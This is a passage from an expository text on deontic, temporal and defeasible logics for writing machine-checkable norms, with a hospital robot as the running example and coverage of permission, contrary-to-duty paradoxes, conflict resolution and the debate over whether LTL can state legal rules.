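*Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* distinguishes permission from both physical ability and institutional power, which lets someone change who owes what to whom. Even if the hospital forbids its robot to sign for drug deliveries, the robot's signature may still bind the hospital to pay. V can mark the signing as a violation, but the resulting debt needs a separate atomic statement.

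### Norms as forbidden transitions

Instead of marking bad states, one can mark bad steps. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues, in *On the Logic of Normative Systems* (2007), introduced Normative Temporal Logic (NTL) on this basis. A normative system n is a set of arrows in the transition system that the norms forbid. NTL has the grammar of CTL, but in place of A and E it has Oₙ and Pₙ:

- Oₙ is followed by a temporal formula that must hold on every run from the current state that avoids the forbidden arrows.
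- Pₙ is followed by one that must hold on at least one such run.

If n forbids nothing, Oₙ and Pₙ are just A and E.

Let n forbid the robot to idle in Loaded and to go from Called to Ward. In Loaded, Oₙ F lab is true, because the only legal step leads to the laboratory. In Called, Pₙ X ward is false. The arrow to the ward is still there, however, so EX ward remains true and the robot can break the norm. If another normative system m forbids only the idling, then in Called

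¬Pₙ X ward ∧ Pₘ X ward

is true. A hospital that is thinking of changing its rules can thus compare the old and the new ones in a single formula, which is harder with one violation marker for everything.

A normative system must allow at least one transition out of every state. This condition guarantees that Oₙ Xp implies Pₙ Xp, just as SDL's requirement that there always be an ideal world guarantees that Op implies Pp.

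Forbidden arrows are a clumsy way to state duties that allow some delay. Suppose the hospital lets the loaded robot wait a while, as long as it eventually delivers. If n forbids the arrow from Loaded to itself, the robot may not wait even one step, but if n leaves that arrow legal, the robot may wait forever. To allow three steps of waiting, the designer has to split Loaded into several states that count them. Marking states with V can also require extra states. If the robot could enter the ward from either Dock or Called, and only the entry from Dock was forbidden, the designer would need a second copy of the Ward state to mark the difference.

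*I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) still uses the idea of norms as removals. It adds operators to alternating-time temporal logic that grant an action to an agent, or revoke it, wherever some condition holds. In one example, two robots carry an oxygen tank to a patient, and the tank shouldn't get warm on the way. An update revokes one robot's action of moving left until the pair have reached the patient's room, so they can no longer cross the warm balcony first. Galimullin and colleagues prove that such removals reproduce two earlier accounts of "social laws" for agents. The drawback is that a revoked action is unavailable, so the norm becomes a hard constraint. Likewise, granting an action gives the robot a new ability, which permission alone doesn't do.

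### Permissions that a norm lays down

Neither SDL nor CTL* can express strong permission, as the example of the two hospitals and their chimes shows. The truth of an SDL formula depends on which worlds are ideal and what is true in them, and that of a CTL* formula on the states, the arrows and the atomic statements, including V. A rule permitting the robot to chime changes none of these if nothing already forbade chiming. The two hospitals therefore have the same models, and every formula has the same truth value in both, although only one has a strong permission. The same argument applies to NTL, since both hospitals forbid the same transitions.

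SDL goes further and rules out legal gaps, because it is a theorem of SDL that every statement is obligatory, optional or forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a website that stored people's search data before any law dealt with the practice. Intuitively, the law had not made this obligatory, forbidden or permitted. One remedy the encyclopedia describes is an extra operator for "according to the normative system", since a system may fail to settle the status of an act even if the act has one.

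Governatori and Rotolo make a related separation between norms and the obligations and permissions they generate. Write a norm as a condition and a consequence joined by ⇒. The hospital can have both

- always ⇒ O¬ward
- call ⇒ P ward

as norms, just as real legal codes contain rules that pull in opposite directions. What it can't have, on their account, is both consequences at once when a nurse calls. Somebody must first establish which norm prevails (override rules are one way to do it), and if nobody can, neither consequence follows. If the permissive norm wins, the robot has a strong permission, written Pₛ ward. Since the win means that no prohibition succeeded, strong permission implies weak permission: Pₛp → Pp. The converse fails, as the silent hospital illustrates.

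A designer who has only CTL* can get the right verdicts by writing the exception into the prohibition, with a rule such as

G(V ↔ (ward ∧ ¬call))

When a nurse calls, the robot can now enter without violation, so E(G¬V ∧ X ward) is true. But the permission is no longer a separate norm, only the condition "∧ ¬call" inside a prohibition. If the hospital adds another ban that covers the ward, such as one on entering any room under quarantine, whoever writes the ban has to remember the permission and write the exception again.

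For real regulations this soon becomes unmanageable. Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues (2008), in *Checking Traces for Regulatory Conformance*, studied the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration for blood banks. In shortened form, two of these are:

1. Except as specified in (2), a blood bank must test every donation for hepatitis B.
2. It is not required to test donations of source plasma (a blood component).

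One could merge them into "test every donation that is not source plasma". However, the full version of the first rule has six exceptions, with qualifications of their own, and other rules refer back to it, such as one requiring that tests for hepatitis B use a screening kit. Dinesh and colleagues point out that merging all this by hand can produce an obligation exponentially longer than the original text.

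They instead extended LTL so that each statement carries a label, either "obligation" or "permission", and can cite other statements. For a single donation, the two rules become:

- Obligation 1: donation ∧ ¬by₂(¬F test) ⇒ F test
- Permission 2: donation ∧ plasma ⇒ ¬F test

The expression by₂(¬F test) means that, by statement 2, the donation need never be tested. To evaluate it, the checker determines whether the condition of statement 2 is true at a given moment. If it is, the checker annotates that moment with the consequence, ¬F test, whatever the blood bank does. The expression is true when the annotations from statement 2 logically imply the formula in brackets.

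For a donation of plasma, statement 2 produces the annotation, so the citation is true and the condition of obligation 1 fails. The blood bank may therefore test the plasma or not. For a donation of whole blood, there is no annotation, so obligation 1 applies, and a run on which the bank never tests the blood does not conform. Every run trivially conforms to a permission, so a permission affects the verdict only when an obligation cites it.

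Citations can also be circular. For example, a statement could require something exactly when that same statement does not require it. Dinesh and colleagues give such paradoxical statements a third truth value, "undetermined".

Checking whether annotations imply a formula takes a lot of computation in the general case. For the blood-bank rules, though, it was enough to check whether the condition of the cited statement holds for the same donation, and a program can do most of that work in advance, at compile time. The prototype handled 12 sentences, 7 obligations and 5 permissions. Compiling them took 26 seconds. The checker then took 12 seconds on synthetic data with 100 donations and 1,042 seconds with 10,000, so the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of donations.

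This logic represents strong permissions as separate norms, which neither SDL nor CTL* can do, but it captures only one of their functions, which is to limit obligations. A rule that the robot may chime has no effect unless an obligation cites it, so a later ban on noise will override the rule unless whoever drafts the ban cites it. The logic also cannot negate a permission or put one inside another norm, as in "the hospital is required to allow visitors".

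### Tea or coffee

Georg Henrik von Wright noticed that "you may work or relax" normally gives permission to do either. The obvious way to put this into SDL is a new axiom:

P(p ∨ q) → (Pp ∧ Pq)

The consequences are disastrous. In SDL, whatever follows logically from something permissible is itself permissible, because a world where p is true is also a world where its consequences are true. So:

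1. p → (p ∨ q) is a truth of propositional logic.
2. Pp → P(p ∨ q) follows from line 1.
3. P(p ∨ q) → (Pp ∧ Pq) is the new axiom.
4. Pp → Pq follows from lines 2 and 3.

Since q can be any statement, once anything is permitted, everything is. If the robot may recharge, for example, it may also drop patients' samples down the stairs. SDL even becomes inconsistent. It makes logical truths obligatory and therefore permissible, so by line 4 contradictions are permissible too. But a contradiction can't be permissible in SDL, because its negation is a logical truth and therefore obligatory.

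CTL* avoids the disaster because it doesn't support the free-choice inference. A run on which "φ or ψ" is true is a run on which φ is true or ψ is true, so E(φ ∨ ψ) is equivalent to Eφ ∨ Eψ. With the violation marker,

E(G¬V ∧ F(tea ∨ coffee))

is equivalent to E(G¬V ∧ F tea) ∨ E(G¬V ∧ F coffee). If the hospital allows tea and forbids coffee, the formula is true. It therefore can't be what the host means by "you may have tea or coffee". Pₙ in NTL has the same defect.

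The stricter "every way" kind of permission does allow a choice between tea and coffee, because A(X(tea ∨ coffee) → X¬V) is equivalent to the conjunction of A(X tea → X¬V) and A(X coffee → X¬V). But it also implies A(X(tea ∧ theft) → X¬V), which means that a visitor who may have tea may also steal while having it. Asher and Bonevac, whose work Governatori and Rotolo discuss, define permission in a similar way but replace the strict "if" with a weaker conditional that tolerates exceptions. Governatori and Rotolo object that the resulting logic can treat logically equivalent statements differently. In a card game, for example, one of "it is obligatory not to lead with a trump" and "it is forbidden to lead with a trump" can hold without the other.

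Their own repair restricts the axiom. It applies to strong permission only, and it releases an alternative only if nothing forbids it:

- (Pₛ(p ∨ q) ∧ O¬p) → Pₛq
- (Pₛ(p ∨ q) ∧ Pp ∧ Pq) → (Pₛp ∧ Pₛq)

They trace the explosion to line 2 of the derivation, and four of their six systems drop the rule behind that line for strong permission. Some of the explosion remains, because if a norm strongly permits something trivial, such as "drink tea or don't", every weak permission becomes a strong one.

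The main reply to the problem is that free choice belongs to pragmatics, the study of what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. On this view, P(tea ∨ coffee) is the correct literal meaning, and the listener infers the rest through the kind of reasoning the philosopher Paul Grice described. A host who allowed only tea would have said "you may have tea", which is shorter and more useful, and the same goes for coffee. Since the host makes the rules and so knows which drinks are allowed, the listener concludes that both are. Some logicians give a similar answer to Ross's paradox, that in SDL "you ought to mail the letter" implies "you ought to mail it or burn it".

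Good evidence supports this reply. A guest who passes on the rules can say "you may have tea or coffee, but I forget which" without contradiction, so free choice isn't part of what the sentence literally means. Free choice also disappears under negation. "You may not have tea or coffee" rules out both drinks, which is what ¬P(tea ∨ coffee) means in SDL. If the sentence without "not" literally meant that both were allowed, its negation should mean only that at least one is not. The evidence is weaker when a host is granting permission rather than reporting it, since "but I forget which" would be very odd. Some linguists therefore still build free choice into the meaning of "may" or "or".

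For anyone who writes rules for a machine, the pragmatic reply implies that the translator must do what the listener does and write P tea ∧ P coffee. This is usually right, but it can fail in SDL when taking one option closes off the other. In an example from Governatori and Rotolo, a customer whose online purchase doesn't fit may exchange it or keep it with a refund of 10, but not both. Suppose the translator writes that the customer may exchange and may have the refund, along with a rule that exchanging makes the refund forbidden. As soon as the customer exchanges, SDL has the refund both permitted and forbidden. The restricted axiom avoids this, because once the refund is forbidden it releases only the permission to exchange. In CTL* the conflict doesn't arise either. Before the customer chooses,

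E(G¬V ∧ X exchange) ∧ E(G¬V ∧ X refund)

is true, and after an exchange the permission for the refund is false. The two verdicts belong to different states, so they don't contradict each other.

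## Broken duties, exceptions and conflicts

If a robot enters the isolation ward without permission, the hospital may still require it to wear a protective cover inside and to report the entry afterwards. These are contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply because the agent has broken another obligation. Any agent that sometimes breaks norms needs them, but SDL cannot state them correctly, and logicians have argued since the 1960s about what to use instead.

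### Chisholm's four sentences

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a situation in which four sentences are true:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones doesn't go.

The story is consistent, and none of the sentences follows from the others. But the most natural translation into SDL, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, leads to a contradiction:

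1. O go
2. O(go → tell)
3. ¬go → O¬tell
4. ¬go
5. O go → O tell, from line 2 by the axiom O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
6. O tell, from lines 1 and 5
7. O¬tell, from lines 3 and 4
8. ¬O¬tell, from line 6 by the axiom Op → ¬O¬p

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other.

The translation puts O in front of the whole conditional in line 2, but in front of only the second half of the conditional in line 3. Giving both conditionals the same form removes the contradiction, but then one of the four sentences follows from another.

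If we move O outwards in line 3, we get O(¬go → ¬tell), which follows from O go. The formula go → (¬go → ¬tell) is a truth of propositional logic, because a conditional with a false first half is true. SDL makes that truth obligatory, and its first axiom then gives O go → O(¬go → ¬tell). In the same way, O go implies O(¬go → tell), so the new formula gives Jones no guidance about what to do if he stays at home.

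If we instead move O inwards in line 2, we get go → O tell. Both this and go → O¬tell follow from ¬go, again because the first half is false. Another defect is that this version leaves both O go and O¬tell in force, which SDL combines into O(go ∧ ¬tell), so Jones ought to turn up unannounced. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* discusses the same "pragmatic oddity" for promises, where someone who breaks a promise ought to keep it and also apologise for breaking it.

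Giving up the axiom Op → ¬O¬p doesn't help much either. Lines 6 and 7 would no longer contradict each other, but Jones would still have two incompatible duties, and nothing in the story suggests that he faces a dilemma.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones distinguish ideal obligations from actual ones. In the promise example, you ideally ought to keep your promise and not apologise, but once you have decided to break it, you actually ought to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes it too easy to escape a duty, because you ought to keep the promise as long as you can still change your mind about breaking it.

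### Gentle murder

James Forrester published a harder case in 1984. Smith must not kill Jones, but if he does kill him, he must do it gently. Smith kills Jones. Van der Torre and Tan (2000), in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, derive the contradiction in SDL. With *gentle* for "Smith kills Jones gently", it goes like this:

1. O¬kill
2. kill → O gentle
3. kill
4. O gentle, from lines 2 and 3
5. O(gentle → kill), because killing someone gently logically implies killing him
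6. O kill, from lines 4 and 5

So Smith ought to kill Jones, which contradicts line 1. The same problem arises with the robot's protective cover. Let *covered* mean that the robot is in the ward with its cover on. Then O covered implies O ward, although the robot has a duty to stay out.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong proposed a solution that separates the gentleness from the killing. There is an event that is a killing, and that event ought to be gentle. The nearest equivalent for the robot is a separate statement, *cover*, that is true whenever the robot has its cover on, inside or outside the ward. O cover doesn't imply O ward, so the contradiction disappears. But SDL then combines O¬ward and O cover into a duty to stay outside the ward with the cover on, which is the pragmatic oddity again.

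Lou Goble instead rejects the principle behind line 6, that whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. But without this principle, a duty to drive on the right and not kill anyone no longer implies a duty not to kill anyone.

### Ranking worlds

SDL divides worlds into ideal ones and the rest, so it can't distinguish a bad world from a worse one. Dyadic deontic logic ranks worlds by how good they are. Its operator O(p|q) means "p is obligatory given q". In Bengt Hansson's 1969 account, O(p|q) is true when p is true in all the best worlds where q is true. An unconditional duty Op is short for O(p|⊤), where ⊤ is any logical truth, so it concerns the best worlds overall.

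There may be no best worlds if the ranking contains an endless series of better and better ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives a definition that covers this case. O(p|q) is true when p and q are both true in some world, and p is true in every q-world at least as good as that one.

For the robot, take this ranking:

| Rank | What the robot does |
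|---|---|
| Best | stays out of the ward |
| Middle | enters with its cover on |
| Worst | enters without its cover |

O¬ward is true because the robot stays out of the ward in the best worlds. O(covered|ward) is true because it wears its cover in the best of the worlds where it enters. The two don't conflict, because they concern different worlds.

Chisholm's sentences work the same way. In the best worlds Jones goes and tells his neighbours, and in the next best he does neither. This makes O go, O(tell|go) and O(¬tell|¬go) all true. These formulas are also independent, since reordering the worlds where Jones stays at home can make O(¬tell|¬go) false without affecting O go.

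The drawback is that when the robot enters the ward, we can't infer O covered from the fact *ward* and the duty O(covered|ward). This inference, called factual detachment, fails because the robot isn't in the ward in any of the best worlds. Deontic detachment, the inference from Oq and O(p|q) to Op, does hold. If q is true in all the best worlds, these are also the best q-worlds, so p is true in them. Jones therefore ought to tell his neighbours that he is coming, even though he isn't. If a logic accepted both kinds of detachment without restriction, Chisholm's contradiction would return.

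A conditional duty is of little use if an agent can never draw an unconditional conclusion from it. Many defenders of dyadic logic therefore allow factual detachment when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. Once the robot is in the ward, its presence there at that moment is settled, so it has a duty to wear its cover. But O(ward|ward) is also true, since the robot is in the ward in every world where it is in the ward. The restricted rule therefore yields O ward, and the logic must drop O¬ward. The robot gets the right instruction, but the logic no longer represents the duty to stay out of the ward, which the robot is breaking.

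Other logicians accept factual detachment without this restriction. They treat "if p, then it ought to be that q" as an ordinary conditional whose second half is an obligation, but one stronger than the → of propositional logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects with Forrester's example. If a man is going to kill his mother but could still refrain, unrestricted detachment makes it obligatory for him to kill her gently, merely because he is going to kill her.

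A dyadic logic also needs rules for deriving one conditional duty from another. From "the robot must not enter the ward" we would like to infer that it must not enter at night. The obvious rule takes O(p|q) to O(p|q ∧ r), but it would also turn O(¬ward|⊤) into O(¬ward|ward), an impossible duty. Van der Torre and Tan show that the paradox returns even if the rule applies only when p, q and r can all be true together:

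1. O(¬ward|⊤)
2. O(¬covered|⊤), because a robot that stays out of the ward isn't in there with its cover on
3. O(¬covered|ward), by the restricted rule, because a robot can be in the ward without its cover

Line 3 contradicts O(covered|ward). Van der Torre and Tan solve this by restricting the order of the inferences. A reasoner may add conditions to a duty and then weaken what it requires, but may not add conditions after weakening. This blocks line 3 but still lets us infer that the robot must not enter at night.

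### Separating the duties in time

Some contrary-to-duty obligations fall due after the original violation. Suppose you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and you will see her again on Saturday. On Monday you can still keep your promise, so you ought to keep it and have nothing to apologise for on Saturday. Once you have failed to turn up on Friday, you ought to apologise on Saturday. A logic that records when each duty is in force can derive both conclusions without contradiction, because they hold on different days. The same applies to a robot that misses its noon deadline for the medicine and then has to report the delay.

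Chisholm's own example fits this pattern less well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Jones would probably phone his neighbours before setting off. At that time he can still go, so he ought to go and to phone. Once it is settled that he isn't going, the time for the call has passed, so his duty not to phone never comes into force when it could affect what he does.

Adding time doesn't solve Forrester's case, because the duty not to kill and the duty to kill gently concern the same act. While Smith can still refrain from killing, he ought to. Once it is settled that he will kill, a logic with restricted detachment can derive the duty to kill gently, but only by dropping the duty not to kill.

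Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot give an example with no sequence of events. There ought to be no dog at a cottage, and if there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign. If there is a dog, there ought to be a sign. There is a dog. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives a contradiction from these sentences in a logic that combines time with dyadic obligation, even when each statement has an explicit date. The example also involves no actions, which is a problem for solutions that rely on separating actions from circumstances.

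*Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts* (2014) argues that the paradox remains unsolved because it combines several problems. One is how to formalise conditional duties, and another is that what somebody ought to do without qualification depends on context.

### Sorting runs

In LTL, the prohibition on entering the ward is G¬ward, and the rule about the cover is G(ward → covered). Putting both in one compliance formula achieves nothing, because every run that satisfies G¬ward also satisfies G(ward → covered). This is the redundancy that affected Chisholm's third sentence. But if we keep the two formulas separate, they sort the runs into three classes:

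| Class | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G¬ward |
| Compensated | F ward ∧ G(ward → covered) |
| Violating | F(ward ∧ ¬covered) |

Every run belongs to exactly one class. It doesn't matter here that both duties concern the same moment, because LTL has no operator O from which to derive a duty to be in the ward.

The formulas don't express that a compensated run is better than a violating one. G¬ward is false of both, while G(ward → covered) is true of both compliant and compensated runs. A program can classify a run by checking G¬ward first and G(ward → covered) second, but the ranking then comes from the program.

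CTL* can take into account whether the robot had a better option:

G¬ward ∨ (¬EG¬ward ∧ G(ward → covered))

The formula is true of a run on which the robot stays out of the ward. It is also true of a run on which the robot had no way to stay out from the start and always wears its cover inside. However, if the robot could have stayed out, the formula is false of both compensated and violating runs.

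Gasparini, Norman and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Imperatives and Deadlines*, handle a contrary-to-duty obligation by recording violations. In their example, a coalition of drones, helicopters and boats guards an area of sea. When an unauthorised boat enters, some member must intercept it within three time steps. If none does, some member must send a report to headquarters within another three steps. If *missed* is true when the first deadline passes without an interception, the second duty is

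G(missed → (report ∨ X report ∨ XX report ∨ XXX report))

Their own norm language, còir, keeps a record of past violations, which can activate further norms. An LTL model checker can then test whether the norms work as intended. For example, they tried to write a norm requiring exactly one member to intercept each boat. The model checker found a run on which a drone and a helicopter both intercepted the same boat without a violation, because the duty counted as fulfilled as soon as one of them began. A check with three coalition members, two unauthorised boats and all the norms took 25 hours. Shortening the deadlines to one step reduced this to 16 minutes.

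### Rules that give way

A robot that enters the isolation ward when a nurse calls has broken no duty, because its permission is an exception to the ban. Defeasible deontic logic (DDL) represents exceptions with rules whose conclusions can be withdrawn. The hospital's two norms keep their earlier form but get names and a ranking:

- r₁: always ⇒ O¬ward
- r₂: call ⇒ P ward
- r₂ > r₁

The last line belongs to the superiority relation, which specifies which rule wins when two rules conflict. To establish a conclusion, DDL needs a rule that supports it and whose condition is met. Every rule for the opposite conclusion must either have a condition that isn't met or lose to a stronger rule that supports the conclusion.

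If no nurse is calling, rule r₁ supports O¬ward and the condition of r₂ isn't met, so the conclusion is O¬ward. If the fact *call* is added, both rules apply, and because r₂ is stronger, the conclusion is P ward. O¬ward no longer follows in DDL once the fact is added. This can't happen in SDL or LTL, where whatever follows from a set of formulas still follows when the set grows. In SDL, adding *call* to the hospital's norms made them contradictory.

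DDL also has rules called defeaters, which can block a conclusion but never establish one. With a defeater for fire alarms, for example, the robot would have no duty to stay out during an alarm, but no explicit permission to enter either.

Suppose the hospital now starts disinfecting the ward with ultraviolet light and adds a stronger prohibition:

- r₃: disinfecting ⇒ O¬ward
- r₃ > r₂

When a nurse calls during disinfection, the conclusion is O¬ward again, and DDL withdraws the permission. The existing rules stay as they were.

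In LTL, the designer has to write the exception into the prohibition by hand, as with the violation marker V. The first two rules become

G(ward → call)

The prohibition during disinfection is easy to add as a second formula, because it only rules out further runs:

G(ward → call) ∧ G(disinfecting → ¬ward)

But suppose the hospital then permits the robot to enter whenever there is a fire, even without a call and during disinfection. No additional conjunct can express this, because adding a conjunct never makes a formula true of more runs. The designer has to rewrite both parts:

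G(ward → (call ∨ fire)) ∧ G((disinfecting ∧ ¬fire) → ¬ward)

In DDL, the hospital adds one rule, fire ⇒ P ward, and ranks it above r₁ and r₃. Someone still has to decide on the ranking, but the prohibitions can stay as they are.

Daniel Bonevac treats contrary-to-duty obligations as exceptions too. He proposes a conditional that allows exceptions, so that when you break your promise, the duty to apologise prevails over the duty not to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this confuses the violation of a duty with its defeat. You broke the promise, but nothing overrode your duty to keep it, and a logic should be able to represent that.

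Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo deal with this through a connective, ⊗, that links a duty to what must happen if the agent breaks it. With it, the first rule becomes

r₁: always ⇒ O¬ward ⊗ O covered

If the robot is in the ward and nobody has called, DDL derives O¬ward. The robot is breaking that duty, so DDL also derives O covered. The two can coexist because DDL, unlike SDL, doesn't make every logical consequence of a duty obligatory, so O ward doesn't follow from O covered. When a nurse calls, the permission defeats O¬ward. The robot then has no violation to compensate for, so DDL doesn't derive O covered either.

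### Duties that cannot all be met

The axiom Op → ¬O¬p rules out conflicts between duties, but people do get into them. Someone may promise one friend to meet Jones and another friend not to. Dropping the axiom isn't enough to represent this, because the rest of SDL makes everything obligatory as soon as two duties conflict:

1. Op
2. O¬p
3. O(¬p → q), from line 1, because p implies ¬p → q
4. Oq, from lines 2 and 3

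Since q can be any statement, somebody who has made incompatible promises would also be obliged to burn the house down.

Conflicting requirements cause a related problem in LTL. They cannot be satisfied together, as when the only way to the laboratory led through the forbidden ward, and every formula follows from an unsatisfiable set. If one nurse needs the robot in the laboratory at the next step (X lab) and another needs it in the ward (X ward), every robot will fail model checking, and synthesis will find no strategy. A robot that helps one nurse fails in the same way as one that helps neither. Some planners therefore weigh violations against each other instead of requiring an agent to satisfy every norm.

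The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to weaken SDL so that it tolerates conflicts. One is to stop combining duties into a joint duty, and another is to stop deriving new duties from the logical consequences of old ones. These changes also block harmless inferences. Suppose that, besides your incompatible promises, you ought to visit Tom and ought to give him a letter if you visit him. In these weaker logics, it doesn't follow that you ought to give him the letter. Adaptive logics are designed to avoid this by suspending a principle of SDL only for the duties that conflict.

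In 1973, Bas van Fraassen tried to combine duties only when they are compatible, which led to another paradox. From "honour your father or your mother" and "do not honour your mother", we want to infer a duty to honour your father. These duties are compatible, so we can combine them into O(father ∧ ¬mother) and infer O father. But suppose you have the conflicting duties Op and O¬p. We can weaken Op to O(father ∨ p), which is compatible with O¬p. Combining them gives O(father ∧ ¬p), and therefore O father, although neither original duty had anything to do with your father. Van der Torre and Tan apply the same remedy as for gentle murder, which is that a reasoner must combine duties first and weaken them afterwards. This permits the inference in the first case and blocks it in the second.

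Many conflicts have an obvious resolution. In Plato's dilemma, you have agreed to meet a friend for lunch, but your child is choking and you have to rush to the hospital. The duty to the child overrides the appointment, and DDL represents this with a single entry in the superiority relation. DDL is less helpful when neither duty outranks the other. If the robot's two nurses have equally strong claims and the rules treat *lab* and *ward* as incompatible, DDL derives neither duty. The robot may then stay in its dock, although it surely ought to help one of them.

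### Priorities as penalties

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) uses answer set programming (ASP) as an alternative to DDL. In ASP, a programmer writes rules and a solver searches for answer sets, which are sets of statements that satisfy the rules and contain nothing the rules don't support. The programmer can also add weak constraints. An answer set may violate these, but each violation adds a penalty with a weight and a level. The solver minimises the total penalty at the highest level first, then at each lower level in turn.

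In their encoding, the solver guesses for each action whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. Ordinary rules discard guesses where an action is both obligatory and forbidden, where the agent doesn't do something obligatory, or where it does something forbidden. A low-level penalty on every obligation and prohibition keeps out any that the norms don't call for. Weak constraints at higher levels then represent the norms themselves:

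| Norm | When the penalty applies |
|---|---|
| Conditional duty | its condition is true, but the duty is missing from the answer set |
| Duty with an exception | the duty is missing and the exception doesn't apply |
| Contrary-to-duty obligation | the agent hasn't done what the first duty required, and the second duty is missing |

In Plato's dilemma, the penalty is at level 3 for omitting the duty to the child and at level 2 for omitting the lunch. An ordinary rule excludes doing both. The solver finds one best answer set, which contains the duty to help the child. Weights allow finer comparisons within a level. If three minor duties together matter as much as one major duty, each minor duty gets a third of the major duty's weight.

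Another of their tests combines an exception with a contrary-to-duty obligation. A cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, it may have a fence. Hatschka and colleagues keep exceptions separate from contrary-to-duty obligations, because treating the rule about white fences as an exception ("there may be a fence if it is white") would make a white fence entirely acceptable. They apply the seaside exception to both duties. When they gave the solver a seaside cottage with a fence, it found no duty to paint the fence white.

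One weakness of the encoding is that it drops broken duties. The solver discards every answer set with an unfulfilled duty, so as soon as an inland cottage has a fence, the prohibition on fences disappears from the answer set and the violation remains only as a penalty. In DDL with ⊗, the broken duty stays among the conclusions. However, penalties can rank two violating behaviours, which a single LTL formula can't do.

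Hatschka and colleagues compared their ASP method with an earlier DDL system on a version of the video game Pac-Man where the player must not eat ghosts. In each case, a reasoner filtered a trained agent's moves over 1,000 games. With ASP, the agent ate about 0.03 ghosts per game and a game took 6.7 seconds on average, compared with about 0.04 ghosts and 10.1 seconds with DDL. This comparison is only weak evidence about exceptions and conflicts, since the norm was a plain prohibition. They also tested ASP on norms with an exception and priorities, but didn't compare it with a DDL system there.

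The method gives every penalty a weight and a level, so it assumes that any two duties can be compared. It also has difficulty with duties to maintain a condition. An agent that must "see to it that the child stays dry" has to avoid splashing the child, foresee rain and keep the child indoors. Hatschka and colleagues suggest that extensions of ASP with temporal operators may handle such norms better.

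## The dispute over whether LTL can state norms

A compliance formula such as G(q → p) is true of exactly the runs on which an agent obeys a norm. Whether the formula also states the norm is an old question. *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, presented by Governatori at a 2015 conference on AI and law, argues that LTL may be unsuitable for norms. The question matters for a lot of existing software. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024), a review of 46 studies on checking companies' procedures against regulations, found that LTL seems to be the most popular language for the rules, although researchers still disagree about whether it is the right one.

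### A fictional Privacy Act

Governatori invented a short statute modelled on Australian privacy law. In paraphrase:

- Section 1: nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
- Section 2: destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
- Section 3: nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

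The Act defines personal and medical information so that they don't overlap. With the atomic statements *collect* (for personal information), *medical* (for collecting medical information), *order* and *destroy*, it comes down to four norms:

1. *collect* is forbidden, but *destroy* compensates for a violation.
2. If *order*, then *collect* is permitted.
3. *medical* is forbidden.
4. If *collect* is permitted, so is *medical*.

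Suppose a company without a court order collects personal and medical information at once, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the illegal collection, but doesn't mean the company was ever permitted to collect personal information. If it had been, there would have been nothing to excuse. The exception in section 3 therefore doesn't apply, and the company broke the law by collecting medical information.

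Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, law professors and corporate lawyers. All agreed without hesitation that collecting the medical information was illegal. He admits this was only an informal check and that a court would have to settle the matter, but his critics also accept that the collection was illegal.

His argument that LTL gives the wrong verdict has five premises:

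- A prohibition is a maintenance obligation, so "*collect* is forbidden" becomes G¬collect.
- Permission is the absence of a prohibition, so "*collect* is permitted" becomes ¬G¬collect, which is equivalent to F collect.
- Where a permission overrides a prohibition, the prohibition applies only if the condition of the permission is false.
- The compensated prohibition becomes ¬collect ⊗ destroy. This is true of a run if the company never collects, or if it collects at some moment and destroys at that moment or later.
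- A company complies if the formulas are true at every state of its run.

The operator ⊗ is needed because the obvious LTL translation of section 2 fails. It gives the rule "If collecting is forbidden and the company collects, it must destroy" the condition G¬collect ∧ collect, which is a contradiction. In SDL, the corresponding condition O¬collect ∧ collect is consistent and describes a violation.

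The premises lead to this translation of the four norms:

- N1: ¬order → (¬collect ⊗ destroy)
- N2: order → F collect
- N3: G¬collect → G¬medical
- N4: F collect → F medical

N3 is the ban on collecting medical information, with its exception written in as a condition. The company's run looks like this:

| Step | 1 | 2 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| True there | collect, medical | destroy | none |

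At step 1, N1 is true because the company later destroys what it collected. N2 is true because there is no order. N3 is true because the company collects, which makes G¬collect false. N4 is true because the company collects both kinds of information. From step 2 on, the company collects nothing more, so all four formulas remain true. The company therefore complies under the translation, although the lawyers say it doesn't.

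In *No Time for Compliance*, Governatori and Hashmi (2015) make the same kind of argument against systems that use LTL to check business processes.

### Three formulas in reply

Alechina, Dastani and Logan replied in 2016 that the fault lies in N1–N4, and mainly in translating "permitted" as "will eventually happen". N3 is the clearest example. It is supposed to mean that if collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information, but its condition, G¬collect, means that the company never collects personal information. Once the company breaks that ban, the condition is false and N3 no longer rules out collecting medical information, although in law a ban still applies after someone breaks it.

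The translation also counts some companies that obey the Act as violators. A company that obtains a court order and never uses it violates N2. One that uses its order to collect personal information but leaves medical information alone violates N4. Governatori notices that N3 and N4 together make F collect and F medical equivalent, and calls this harmless for his purposes. But it weakens his case, because N1–N4 would be a poor translation of the Act even if they had classified his example correctly.

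Alechina and her co-authors instead sort the runs into three classes. Slightly simplified, their formulas are:

| Class | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G(order ∨ (¬collect ∧ ¬medical)) |
| Weakly compliant | F(¬order ∧ collect) ∧ G((¬order ∧ collect) → F destroy) ∧ G(¬order → ¬medical) |
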